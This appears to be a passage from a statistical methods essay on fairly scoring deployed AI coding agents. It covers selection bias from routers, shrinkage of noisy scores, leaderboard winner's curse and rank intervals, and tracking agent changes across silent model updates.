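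Staiger and colleagues found that attenuation biases the scores of individual teachers. The scores still had no forecast bias across teachers, because the errors and the teachers' true effectiveness offset each other. Chetty and colleagues had thought this combination unlikely. The offset presumably depends on which teachers get which pupils, so there is little reason to expect it when routers and users assign tasks to agents.

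### Substitutes for a prior score

A one-off task needs some other measure of baseline difficulty, set before anyone assigns the task. The closest substitute is the result of a reference agent, an unchanging agent that attempts every task on a separate copy of the code.

Evidence from benchmarks suggests that other agents' results are a good guide to a task's difficulty. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) predicted whether an agent would solve a task from the share of other agents that had solved it. Its measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, and 0.84 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at the command line. It rose to 0.93 and 0.92 when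 the predictions also used an estimate of each agent's ability, based on its model and scaffold. That version gives each task a single difficulty for all agents, so its accuracy suggests that the same tasks tend to be hard for different agents.

A single reference agent measures task difficulty more coarsely than several do. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) analyzes 45,769 coding tasks that one agent had attempted an average of 4.8 times each. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks every time and never solved 32.5%. Its results can't distinguish the unsolved tasks that were just beyond its ability from those that no agent could do, and comparing two stronger agents depends on that distinction. Several reference agents of different strengths would help, but none should share a model with an agent under evaluation, because that model's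 particular weaknesses would be mistaken for task difficulty.

The computing cost of running the reference agent is modest. Ge and colleagues put an average run through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, or at most a dollar a task. Grading may cost more, because many live tickets lack the tests that check answers on a benchmark, and someone would have to read the agent's work instead.

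**Human time estimates.** Many software teams already estimate how long a ticket will take before work starts. The time a task takes people is closely related to how hard it is for AI. *BRIDGE* (2026) infers each task's difficulty from which models solve it, and this difficulty explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human completion time.

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by how long tasks take humans. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average in METR's main set of tasks (a slope of about 0.6). At that rate, an agent that solves half of one-hour tasks would solve about 35% of two-hour tasks. METR leaves a domain out of its main analysis if doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most models.

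Most of this evidence uses the times people actually took, which are more reliable than forecasts made before assignment. Times also depend on who does the task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a repository's own maintainers to fix the same issues. With METR's average slope, multiplying a time estimate by five lowers the expected success rate from 50% to about 20%. If maintainers estimated one agent's tasks and contractors another's, the resulting error could be larger than any real difference between the agents. An error that multiplies every estimate by the same amount is harmless, because the adjustment depends only on how long tasks take relative to each other.

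Human time also doesn't capture some kinds of difficulty. Among tasks that take humans equally long, the models in the same study did worse on "messier" ones, such as those in a changing environment. Price can be an even worse measure of difficulty. METR (2026) notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, a job's price was unrelated to whether models succeeded. METR could not explain why.

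**Predictions from the task text.** A description of the task is nearly always available, but how much it reveals depends on how the analyst uses it. Al-Haque and Johnson tried 27 measures of wording, such as length and ambiguous pronouns, and got an AUC of 0.60. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate each task against a list of criteria, and then predicted difficulty from the ratings. Their AUCs for new tasks were:

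| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success only | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Agent and task description | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Also the repository and tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| Also the correct solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

The description adds 0.06 or 0.07 on three of the benchmarks and nothing on GSO, where the task is to make software run faster. Predictions also transfer poorly to other benchmarks. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and tested on SWE-bench Pro or GSO, the best AUCs were 0.70 and 0.74 respectively, so a company would do better to train on its own tasks.

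Nobody has the correct solution when a task arrives, so it can't serve as a baseline measure. This rules out the strongest predictor in Al-Haque and Johnson's study, the size and shape of the correct fix, which had an AUC of 0.85 on its own. Features of the repository did almost as well, at 0.84, and an analyst can measure those in advance. However, Al-Haque and Johnson divided tasks at random between training and testing, so most repositories probably appeared in both. The number of files and folders may have predicted success partly because it identified the repository, and the model had learned how often the agent succeeded there. This doesn't matter for a company scoring agents on its own code, where the same repositories recur, but the predictions would probably be worse for a new repository.

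A difficulty measure can predict success very well, with a high AUC, and still leave the comparison between agents biased, because it can miss what users look at when they choose an agent.

### When the log hides part of the difficulty

Suppose agents C and D both work on tasks that their company logs as "hard". The log doesn't distinguish the moderate tasks from the severe ones, and users give D most of the severe ones because they trust it more.

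| | Share of C's tasks | Solved by C | Share of D's tasks | Solved by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 80% | 60% | 20% | 65% |
| Severe | 20% | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| All logged as "hard" | 100% | 52% | 100% | 33% |

D is 5 points better than C on each kind of task, but C appears to lead by 19 points overall. Adjusting for the "hard" label doesn't change this, because every task has it. More data would only make the analyst more confident that C is better.

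The analyst now adds a reference agent that solves 90% of moderate tasks and 10% of severe ones, making it a much more accurate measure of difficulty than most real ones. The analyst then compares C and D separately on the tasks the reference agent solved and on those it failed. C still leads by about 6 points in both groups (59% to 53%, and 32% to 26%). Even among the tasks the reference agent solved, D has a larger share of severe ones. Staiger and colleagues describe this attenuation, which here is large enough to rank the wrong agent first.

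Running the reference agent twice on each task would show how much its results depend on chance. The analyst could then enlarge the adjustment to compensate, much as Staiger and colleagues do with a corrected value-added model. But if some severe bugs are consistently easy for the reference agent but hard for C and D, a second run will give the same misleading result.

### Overlap, and what not to adjust for

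Adjustment also requires overlap, meaning each agent must have some chance of receiving every kind of task. If a router had sent all the hard tasks to B, the regression would still produce an adjusted score for A, but only by assuming that difficulty reduces A's performance as much as B's. Even if A could not solve any hard tasks, the log would not show it.

The need for overlap can conflict with the advice to record whatever the router used. A router might send every task rated above 7 out of 10 to a large model and the rest to a small one. The rating fully explains the assignment, but the two models never receive tasks with the same rating, so the analyst has nothing to compare unless the router sometimes departs from its rule. With a less rigid router, the analyst can limit the comparison to the kinds of task that both agents received. The result then applies only to that mix of tasks,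 which may leave out the hardest work.

Adjusting for something the agent itself affects causes the same kind of error as keeping only the pull requests that reviewers discussed. For example, a weak agent gets stuck and uses more tokens (the units of text a model processes) even on easy tasks. Token use and rounds of review are tempting controls because both also increase with task difficulty.

Suppose agents E and F each get 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. E solves 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, and F solves 90% and 40%. E needs long runs only for hard tasks, while F needs them for every task. If an analyst tries to adjust for difficulty by comparing only long runs, E's success rate is 50% and F's is 65%. E looks 15 points worse because all its long runs were on hard tasks, while half of F's were on easy ones. Without the adjustment, E correctly leads by 72.5% to 65%. Adjusting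 for a difficulty rating causes the same problem if someone revised the rating after watching the agent struggle, and so does adjusting for the size of the agent's own code change.

### Estimating from router logs

Instead of fitting a regression, an analyst can reweight the log so that each agent's tasks resemble the full set. If $p_j(X_i)$ is the assignment probability, the chance that a task with characteristics $X_i$ goes to agent $j$, the estimated success rate of agent $j$ on all $n$ tasks is

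$$\hat V_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \text{ done by } j} \frac{Y_i}{p_j(X_i)}$$

A received 100 of the 900 hard tasks, so each counts nine times. It received 900 of the 1,100 easy tasks, so each counts 1.22 times. After reweighting, A's success rate on all 2,000 tasks is 67.5% and B's is 74.75%. B's lead of 7.25 points is slightly larger than the regression's 6.8, because the regression gives extra weight to the kinds of task that were split more evenly between the agents.

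Weighting makes the estimate depend heavily on rare assignments. If A had succeeded by luck on five more hard tasks, its raw success rate would have risen by 0.5 percentage points and its weighted rate by 2.25. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which reduces this noise but brings back some of the bias.

A doubly robust estimator combines weighting with a model that predicts outcomes. For each task and agent, it calculates

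$$\hat Y_i(j) = \hat r_j(X_i) + \frac{\mathbf{1}[i \text{ done by } j]\,\big(Y_i - \hat r_j(X_i)\big)}{\hat p_j(X_i)}$$

where $\hat r_j(X_i)$ is the predicted outcome if agent $j$ does the task. The second term is zero for tasks the agent didn't do. For the others, it corrects the prediction by the actual error, scaled up to represent similar tasks that went elsewhere. If the model predicted 0.4, the assignment probability was 0.1 and the agent succeeded, the result is 0.4 + 0.6/0.1 = 6.4. That number is meaningless for one task, but the average over many tasks is accurate if either the predictions or the assignment probabilities are right.

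This protection does not extend to hidden difficulty. Both parts of the formula use only the recorded characteristics, so if the log recorded only the "hard" label, they would still put C 19 points ahead of D. Frauen and colleagues recommend a related method, double machine learning, which uses flexible models to predict both the outcome and the assignment, then works with what those predictions leave unexplained. It suits logs with long prompts and many other details, but it too works only if the log contains whatever drove the assignment.

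*Causal LLM Routing* tests such corrections on 44,241 prompts that 13 language models had all answered. To imitate a real log, the experiment kept only one model's answer to each prompt and used these answers to train routers. When cost was ignored, a router trained without correcting for selection scored 66.9 out of 100. Routers trained with various corrections scored 83.3 to 85.0, close to the 86.0 of a router trained on all the answers. The 83.3 came from a method that only fitted a separate outcome model for each language model, so most of the gain did not need weighting. When cost counted for more, one of the corrected methods did worse than the uncorrected one.

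The simulated sorting was also fairly mild. Every model had a chance of receiving every prompt, so overlap was never a problem. A model was more likely to receive a prompt if it answered that prompt well, which made all the models look better than they were. For instance, a model that is right half the time on some kind of prompt would be right about 70% of the time in the log. A better model would have an even higher rate, so a router trained on the log could usually pick the right model even though the success rates were wrong. That is enough for routing, but estimating an agent's contribution requires the difference between success rates to be accurate.

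When users give the hardest work to the best agent, they create the opposite pattern, which reversed the order of C and D. According to Frauen and colleagues, it is an open question whether the logged context, including the prompt, contains enough information to adjust for how routers assign queries.

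## Small samples, shrinkage and rankings

Even a perfect adjustment for difficulty leaves luck in the scores. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks in the long run will solve at least 40 of its next 50 (80%) about 8% of the time. Among a dozen such agents, one will typically score that high by luck alone. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each score toward the group average, and moves it further when the agent has done fewer tasks.

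### How much of a lead to believe

Let $\hat\mu_j$ be agent $j$'s adjusted score and $\mu_j$ its true contribution, both measured from the group average. The analyst wants a weight $w$ such that $w\hat\mu_j$ predicts $\mu_j$ as closely as possible. If the noise in the score has variance $s_j^2$ and is unrelated to the agent's contribution, the average squared error of the prediction is

$$E\big[(w\hat\mu_j-\mu_j)^2\big]=(1-w)^2\sigma_\mu^2+w^2s_j^2$$

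where $\sigma_\mu^2$ is the variance of true contributions across agents. The first term is the cost of shrinking real differences, and the second is the cost of keeping luck. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w=\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2+s_j^2}$$

This weight is the score's reliability, and the shrunken score is the group average plus the reliability times the agent's lead over that average. *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics* (Walters, 2024) derives the same formula from Bayes' rule, using the spread of the whole group as the prior belief about each member.

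Suppose agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 70%. The outcome of one task then has a variance of about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so an average over 50 tasks has a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Reliability is 25/(25 + 42), or 0.37, so an agent that scored 80% gets a shrunken score of 73.7%.

| Tasks per agent | Noise (standard deviation, points) | Reliability | A 10-point lead shrinks to |
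|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 0.86 | 8.6 |
| 500, all sharing one shock | 3.6 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| 500, in ten batches with separate shocks | 2.3 | 0.83 | 8.3 |

The last two rows add a shared shock, such as a week of failing test servers, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one shock affects all of an agent's tasks, no number of tasks can raise reliability above 25/34, or about 0.74. Spreading the work over ten weeks helps much more than adding tasks, though the agent may have changed since the earlier weeks.

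The analyst also has to estimate $\sigma_\mu^2$. Walters subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the raw scores. With 50 tasks each, the raw scores in this example would have a variance of about 67, and subtracting 42 leaves 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 points. The raw scores therefore overstate how much the agents differ (a standard deviation of 8.2 points), and the shrunken scores understate it (3.1).

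Estimating this variance requires many agents. By Walters' formula, an estimated variance of 25 would have a standard error of 9.5 with 100 agents and 42 with five. A company comparing five products can't tell from its own scores how far to shrink them, and would have to use an estimate from a larger comparison.

When the spread is known, shrinkage reduces the typical error with 50 tasks from 6.5 points to 4.0. A theorem of James and Stein, which Walters explains, shows that the improvement doesn't depend on a bell-shaped distribution of contributions. For three or more agents with equally noisy scores, a suitable amount of shrinkage toward any fixed value lowers the expected total squared error, although the error for a particular agent can go up.

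### Why the leader is overrated

Suppose ten agents each solve 70% of tasks in the long run, and each does 50 different tasks. The highest of the ten scores will average about 80%. Whoever picks that agent will then see it solve about 70% of its next tasks and may conclude that it got worse. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It happens because ranking by a noisy score selects for luck as well as ability. With 500 tasks each, the top score would average about 73%.

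Real differences between agents weaken the effect but don't remove it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it on SWE-bench Verified, using a February 2026 snapshot of 173 systems and 500 tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, with replacement, ranked all the systems on that draw, and subtracted the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw. They averaged this difference over 5,000 draws and scaled it down, because a smaller set of tasks is noisier than the full benchmark.

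The two systems tied for first place scored 79.2%, or 78.3% after subtracting the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Sorting can cause much larger errors, but 0.9 points is still large compared with the margins by which systems take the lead. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, ranked the systems on one half and rescored them on the other. The first-placed system's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. The uncorrected errors are larger than 0.9 because half a benchmark has fewer tasks. Inflation is worst on small benchmarks. The airline part of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, has only 50 tasks, and the leader's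 estimated inflation is 3.1 points. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

In theory, shrinkage also corrects the winner's curse if the analyst has the right distribution of contributions, because a shrunken score is then the best prediction for an agent with that raw score, regardless of how the agent was selected. But in a simulation that Xu and colleagues modelled on SWE-bench Verified, shrinkage removed only 22% of the inflation in the winner's score, while their resampling method removed 85%. Shrinkage probably removed so little because its formula used the spread of all 173 systems. Many of those are far weaker than the leaders, so nearly all the variation looked real, and the formula barely shrank the differences among a few close competitors at the top.

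All the systems on a benchmark attempt the same tasks, so sorting causes none of this inflation. Logs from deployed agents are usually noisier too. When two agents attempt the same 500 tasks and get the same result on 85% of them, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If each attempts a different set of 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2.9 points.

### Rank intervals and tiers

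Even after scores are corrected, the first-placed system may not be the best one. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the top three systems came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of draws. For each of the top two, the middle 80% of ranks ran from 1st to 6th. Xu and colleagues group systems into a tier if their rank intervals all share at least one rank, which puts 13 systems in the leading tier.

The size of the leading tier, 13 systems, depends heavily on the method. With intervals that hold 99% of the ranks, the tier grows to 29. It shrinks to 4 if the analysis lets results on tasks from the same repository vary together, although Xu and colleagues treat this version as a stress test because the benchmark has only 12 repositories. The estimated inflation of the top score hardly changes under the stress test, so it is more robust than the size of the tier.

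In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) compared the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified in pairs, 45 in all. Huang's rule accepts that one system beats another only if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero and the difference is at least 2 points. Five differences met this rule and held up when the mix of tasks changed, one depended on the mix, and 39 did not meet it. After Huang widened the intervals to allow for making 45 comparisons at once, none met it.

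Pairwise tests can also produce rank intervals. Neuhof and Benjamini's *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) counts how many competitors are significantly better or worse than a given model, after correcting for the number of tests. If two of ten agents are significantly better than a given agent and five are significantly worse, its interval runs from 3rd to 5th. In simulations where some models were exactly tied, these intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for intervals from the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples as many observations as the data contain. Because ties cause this problem, Xu and colleagues draw fewer tasks than the benchmark has, but they don't claim that their intervals cover every system's true rank at once.

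Mogstad and colleagues, whose work Walters summarizes, distinguish a confidence set for one unit's rank from a wider set that covers all the ranks simultaneously. A vendor that wants to know where its own agent ranks needs only the first, but anyone who publishes a full league table needs the second. *csranks* (2024) describes free R software that computes confidence sets for ranks.

### Where shrinkage misleads

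Shrinkage removes noise but not sorting bias. Agent C appeared to lead agent D by 19 points because users gave D the severe bugs. If both agents had done the same number of tasks, C would still lead after shrinkage.

Sorting bias can also make the scores look more reliable than they are. Suppose each agent has 500 tasks, and sorting adds an error to each agent's score that is unrelated to the agent's contribution and has a standard deviation of 5 points. An analyst who subtracts only the noise will estimate the variance of true contributions at 50 instead of 25. The calculated reliability will be 0.92, but the best weight for predicting contributions is 0.46. The shrunken scores would have a forecast bias of 50%.

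A small set of randomly assigned tasks can help correct this. Walters describes how to combine precise but biased estimates with noisy but unbiased ones, as researchers have done for schools that admit some pupils by lottery. In the same example, suppose each agent has thousands of logged tasks and 50 randomly assigned ones. The best prediction has a typical error of 3.5 points using the logs alone, 4.0 using the random tasks alone, and 3.1 using both. The analyst estimates how large the bias typically is by comparing the two kinds of score across agents, so the method requires enough agents to make that estimate.

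Shrunken scores are poor at flagging bad agents that have done few tasks. An agent that solves only 55% of tasks in the long run will have a shrunken score of about 68% on average after ten tasks, which looks close to normal, and about 64% after 50. The shrunken score is still a sensible prediction for the typical agent with that record.

Suppose a company wants to withdraw any agent whose true success rate is below 60%. Agent K has solved 27 of 50 tasks (54%), and agent L has solved 315 of 500 (63%). Both have a shrunken score of 64%, but K's true rate is much less certain. There is about a 16% chance that it is below 60%, compared with 2% for L. Walters gives a rule for such decisions, which Gu and Koenker have studied in detail. If keeping a bad agent is $\xi$ times as harmful as withdrawing a good one, the company should withdraw any agent whose probability of being bad is at least $1/(1+\xi)$.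 With $\xi=10$ the threshold is 9%, so the company should withdraw K and keep L. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50% and it should keep both.

An agent's shrunken score depends on the group used for comparison. An agent that scored 80% on 50 tasks shrinks to 73.7% if the group average is 70%. If the group includes only agents built on the same model, and they average 78% with the same spread, it shrinks to 78.7%. Walters generalizes this by predicting each unit's score from its known characteristics and shrinking toward the prediction, which usually makes the scores more accurate. For agents, the characteristics might be the model, the vendor and the tools, though the model will predict scores less well if results don't carry over from one scaffold to another.

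Shrinking scores toward group averages can give two agents with identical records different scores if they are in different groups. That is acceptable for routing tasks, but a vendor whose payment depends on the score would have a fair complaint.

### When better agents get more work

The standard formula also assumes that an agent's contribution is unrelated to how precisely it is measured. Walters doubts this for teachers and hospitals, because weaker teachers tend to leave the profession sooner and better hospitals tend to attract more patients. The assumption is at least as doubtful for agents, since users and routers send more tasks to the agents they trust. If that trust is justified, agents with few tasks are weaker on average, and the formula pulls their estimates toward an average that is too high for them.

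Suppose half of a company's agents are popular, with 500 tasks each and an average success rate of 74%. The other half are rarely used, with 50 tasks each and an average of 66%. Within each half, true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, so across all agents the average is 70% and the standard deviation is 5 points, as before.

| | Tasks | Raw score | Standard shrunken score | Shrunken toward its own half |
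|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely used agent | 50 | 80% | 73.7% | 68.5% |
| Popular agent | 500 | 73% | 72.6% | 73.3% |

The standard formula narrows the rarely used agent's lead from 7 points to 1 but still ranks it first. Accounting for caseload puts the popular agent almost 5 points ahead.

Agents with fewer tasks can also be better than average. A newly released agent has few tasks, and if agents are improving quickly, it is probably better than the older ones that make up most of the average. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studied a similar case, where the aim was to find US neighbourhoods in which children from low-income families do well as adults. Neighbourhoods with few such children have noisy estimates, but they also tend to be better places for those children to grow up, so standard shrinkage pulled their scores too far down. For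 a few of the 15 measures Chen examined, choosing neighbourhoods by shrunken scores gave worse results than choosing by raw ones.

Chen's alternative, CLOSE, lets both the average and the spread of true values vary with the precision of the estimate. In simulations based on the same data, it achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error on every measure, while standard shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40%. On the measure that a housing programme had used, true values were only mildly related to precision, and standard shrinkage still did better than the raw scores.

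A first check is to plot agents' adjusted scores against their number of tasks. If the scores rise or fall with the number of tasks, the same average isn't a suitable shrinkage target for every agent. Walters suggests regressing the scores on their standard errors, then running a second regression to see whether the spread of true values changes too. For success rates, the number of tasks is a better variable than the standard error, because the standard error depends on the rate itself. With 50 tasks, it is 6.5 percentage points for an agent with a 70% success rate and 4.2 for one with a 90% rate.

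### Which number to report

A buyer or router that wants the most successes on future tasks should use shrunken scores, and adjust the group average for caseload if the plot shows a slope. These scores are predictions, and errors on individual agents matter less when the decision repeats across many agents.

For a decision about one agent, such as whether its vendor has met a contract, the adjusted score is better reported without shrinkage and with an interval. Without shrinkage, the vendor's result doesn't depend on how good the other agents in the group are. The interval shows how uncertain the score is. For 40 successes in 50 tasks, the 95% interval is about 67% to 89%, and it should be wider if the same event affected many of the tasks.

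Unshrunken scores are also the right input for explaining why agents differ. If agents that can run tests are truly 4 points better than those that can't, comparing scores shrunk with a reliability of 0.37 will make the difference appear to be 1.5 points. Walters shows that shrunken scores are the right input when the score is instead used to predict something else, such as how many customers renew, because raw scores understate the relationship and shrinkage corrects this.

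Tiers suit a published comparison, where readers will look straight at the top and bottom of the list, a habit that Gu and Koenker call the "league table mentality". Walters describes a rule, developed with Kline and Rose, for grading large US employers on discrimination. It weighs the benefit of ordering a pair correctly against the harm of ordering it wrongly. If the harm is four times the benefit, the rule separates two agents only when the probability that one is better exceeds 80%. Two agents that scored 80% and 72% on 50 tasks each would share a grade, because the chance that the first is better is only about 70%. With 500 tasks each, the chance would be over 99% and their grades would differ. With three or more agents, the pairwise results can conflict, as when A clearly beats C but B is too close to call against either, so the method sets all the grades together.

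## When the agent or its work changes over time

The reliability formula gives a success from last spring the same weight as one from yesterday, which makes sense only if the agent hasn't changed in between. Most value-added models make the same assumption about teachers. Chetty and colleagues dropped that assumption because recent classes predicted a teacher's current results better than older ones did. They call the change in a teacher's true effect "drift".

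### How the teacher model handles drift

The method starts with the average adjusted score of each class, written $\bar A_{jt}$ for teacher $j$ in year $t$. It then forecasts the teacher's effect in year $t$ from earlier classes:

$$\hat\mu_{jt}=\sum_{s\ge 1}\psi_s\,\bar A_{j,t-s}$$

The weight $\psi_s$ sets how much a class from $s$ years ago counts. Chetty and colleagues choose the weights that best predict current class averages across all teachers, so the data determine how quickly older classes lose influence.

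In elementary mathematics, the average scores of two classes that the same teacher taught one year apart correlate at 0.43. The correlation falls to 0.25 for classes seven years apart and stays roughly there at longer gaps. Luck keeps these correlations below 1, but if teachers never changed, it would lower them equally at every gap. The fall from 0.43 to 0.25 therefore shows that teacher quality drifts over time, and the levelling off suggests that part of a teacher's quality is permanent.

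Suppose a teacher has one class from last year and one from seven years ago, and classes six years apart correlate at 0.27. The best weights are 0.39 for the recent class and 0.14 for the old one, whereas a model that assumes the teacher's quality is fixed would weight them equally.

The method assumes stationarity, meaning that average teacher quality is the same every year and that the correlation between two years' results depends only on how far apart the years are. Both assumptions are doubtful for agents.

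Average quality rises as vendors release better models. Chetty and colleagues rescale test scores within each year and grade, which hides any change in the overall level. If an analyst did the same for agents, an agent that solved 70% of its tasks all year would drop from 5 points above average to 5 points below if the average rose from 65% to 75%. This relative score helps a buyer compare today's products, but the drop doesn't mean the agent got worse.

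The time between two results is also a poor guide to how much the agent changed between them. Results from two weeks ago are very informative if the agent hasn't been updated since, but may be nearly worthless if it has. Changes from memory are more like those in teachers, because an agent that keeps notes on a codebase changes a little with each task.

### One name, many agents

DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). All nine model providers the paper examined offered some kind of versioned name, but only five documented names that customers could pin to a fixed snapshot of the model. Only two published a list showing which snapshot each general name currently pointed to. Hosts can also set up the same model differently. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter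 to GPT-5 by default that OpenAI's own service does not.

A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

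Some changes to an agent are accidental. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the responses of Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic was still adding an affected model to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12, so an analyst would have had to go back and mark the bad period in records already collected.

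Whether a period with outages or bugs should count in the agent's score depends on the score's purpose. A buyer would count it, because outages and bugs are part of what the buyer pays for. A team comparing two sets of instructions would treat the period as a shared shock and exclude it for both.

Anthropic's coding agent had a more complicated case in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Their dates overlapped, so a user who kept the default settings and the model Opus 4.6 could have had all of these configurations:

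| Period in 2026 | What differed from the configuration before March 4 |
|---|---|
| March 4 to 26 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium |
| March 26 to April 7 | Medium effort, and a bug that discarded earlier reasoning |
| April 7 to 10 | The bug only |
| April 10 to 16 | None of the three changes |
| April 16 to 20 | An instruction to keep responses short |

A single score for "Claude Code with Opus 4.6" over these weeks would average them all. Splitting the data by date wouldn't fully separate them, because the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Those sessions probably contained longer tasks than average, so comparing affected and unaffected sessions would mix the bug's effect with the difficulty of the work.

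### Agent, tasks or reviewers

A score can also change when the agent doesn't. Pinna and colleagues found that the acceptance rate of Devin's pull requests rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, from about 60% to about 80%. A straight line explains only about a third of the variation between weeks ($R^2$ = 0.34). Devin may have improved, but its users may also have learned what to ask for, or its tasks or reviewers may have become easier. Pinna and colleagues do not separate these explanations.

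Pinna and colleagues did check the mix of tasks and found that new features' share of Devin's work grew by 9.8 percentage points. Since people accept fewer features than documentation changes, the researchers suggest that the trend may understate Devin's improvement. But if the features replaced bug fixes, more than half of which people rejected, Devin's work might have become easier. The effect is small either way, because even if acceptance rates for two types of task differed by 30 points, moving 9.8% of the work from one to the other would change the overall rate by only about 3 points. The difficulty of tasks within each type could have changed more, and so could the set of users. Developers who got poor results early on probably stopped using Devin, which would raise its later acceptance rate even if the agent didn't improve.

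Merge rates for human pull requests can help show whether reviewers' standards changed. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared four quarters of agent use, in which reviewers merged 85.0%, 84.0%, 85.6% and 85.3% of human pull requests, so reviewers don't seem to have become much more lenient in general. They could still have changed how they treat agents. Qi and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for agents' performance fixes rose from 31–37% to 70% as the agent's track record in the repository improved. Reviewers may come to trust an agent that has done well, or the agent may suit some repositories better than others.

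Individual cases have the same ambiguity. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe two of Devin's pull requests to one project, both handled by the same reviewer. On the earlier one, the reviewer had to ask repeatedly for Devin to leave a file alone, while the later one went through with little discussion. Devin may have improved, the developers may have written better instructions, or the later change may have been easier.

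Devin's trend may also be specific to Pinna and colleagues' sample. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no consistent trend for Devin in Python repositories observed until November 2025. Across all five products, they found no significant difference between quarters after adjusting for the product and the repository. Unlike Pinna and colleagues, they did not require pull requests to have outside comments.

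An agent's score can change even if only its rule for closing inactive pull requests changes. Devin closes a pull request after seven days without activity, and Qi and colleagues found 37 performance fixes that it had closed this way, 26 of them without any human comment. If Devin's vendor extended the limit to a month, fewer pull requests would count as rejected for a while, though the code would be no better.

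A reference agent can help separate these causes if it stays unchanged, which requires a pinned snapshot or a model the company runs itself. Suppose it works on copies of the same incoming tasks, and the same reviewers judge its output without knowing which agent produced it. If its success rate rises from 50% to 56% while the deployed agent's rises from 60% to 72%, about 6 of the 12 points probably come from easier tasks or more lenient reviewers. Asking reviewers to regrade some old work with the dates removed would show how much of those 6 points comes from leniency.

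### How much of the old record to keep

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of 400 tasks. Its vendor then updates it, and it succeeds on 80% of the next 40. Pooling all 440 tasks gives a precise estimate, 61.8% with a standard error of 2.3 points, but 91% of those tasks were done by a version no longer in use. The new tasks alone give 80%, with a standard error of 6.3 points and a 95% interval of about 65% to 90%.

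The 20-point rise is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck, but easier tasks could explain it. An evaluator who chooses between the two estimates before seeing the new results has to judge how much updates usually change the true success rate. With these sample sizes, pooling has the smaller typical error only if the update changed that rate by less than about 6.5 points.

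A compromise is usually better than either. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the changes that updates make to the true success rate, and let $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ be the standard errors of the two rates. If updates are as likely to hurt as to help, the best weight on the new data is

$$w=\frac{s_{\text{old}}^2+\tau^2}{s_{\text{old}}^2+\tau^2+s_{\text{new}}^2}$$

This is shrinkage toward the agent's own past instead of the group average. Here the standard errors are 2.4 and 6.3 points.

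| Typical effect of an update ($\tau$) | Weight on the new data | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 44% | 69% |
| 10 points | 73% | 75% |
| 20 points | 91% | 78% |

A company can estimate $\tau$ from earlier updates, after subtracting the part of each change that luck would produce. If updates usually help, it should add the average gain to the old rate before combining it with the new rate. The choice of $\tau$ soon matters less, because once the new version has done 400 tasks at the same success rate, the new data get 89% of the weight even if $\tau$ is only 5 points.

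### Version stamps

The calculation requires knowing when the agent changed. A version stamp records the model snapshot, scaffold version, instructions, tools, settings and host for each task, and should also record any other models the agent calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions users' reports that Claude Code passed work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs.

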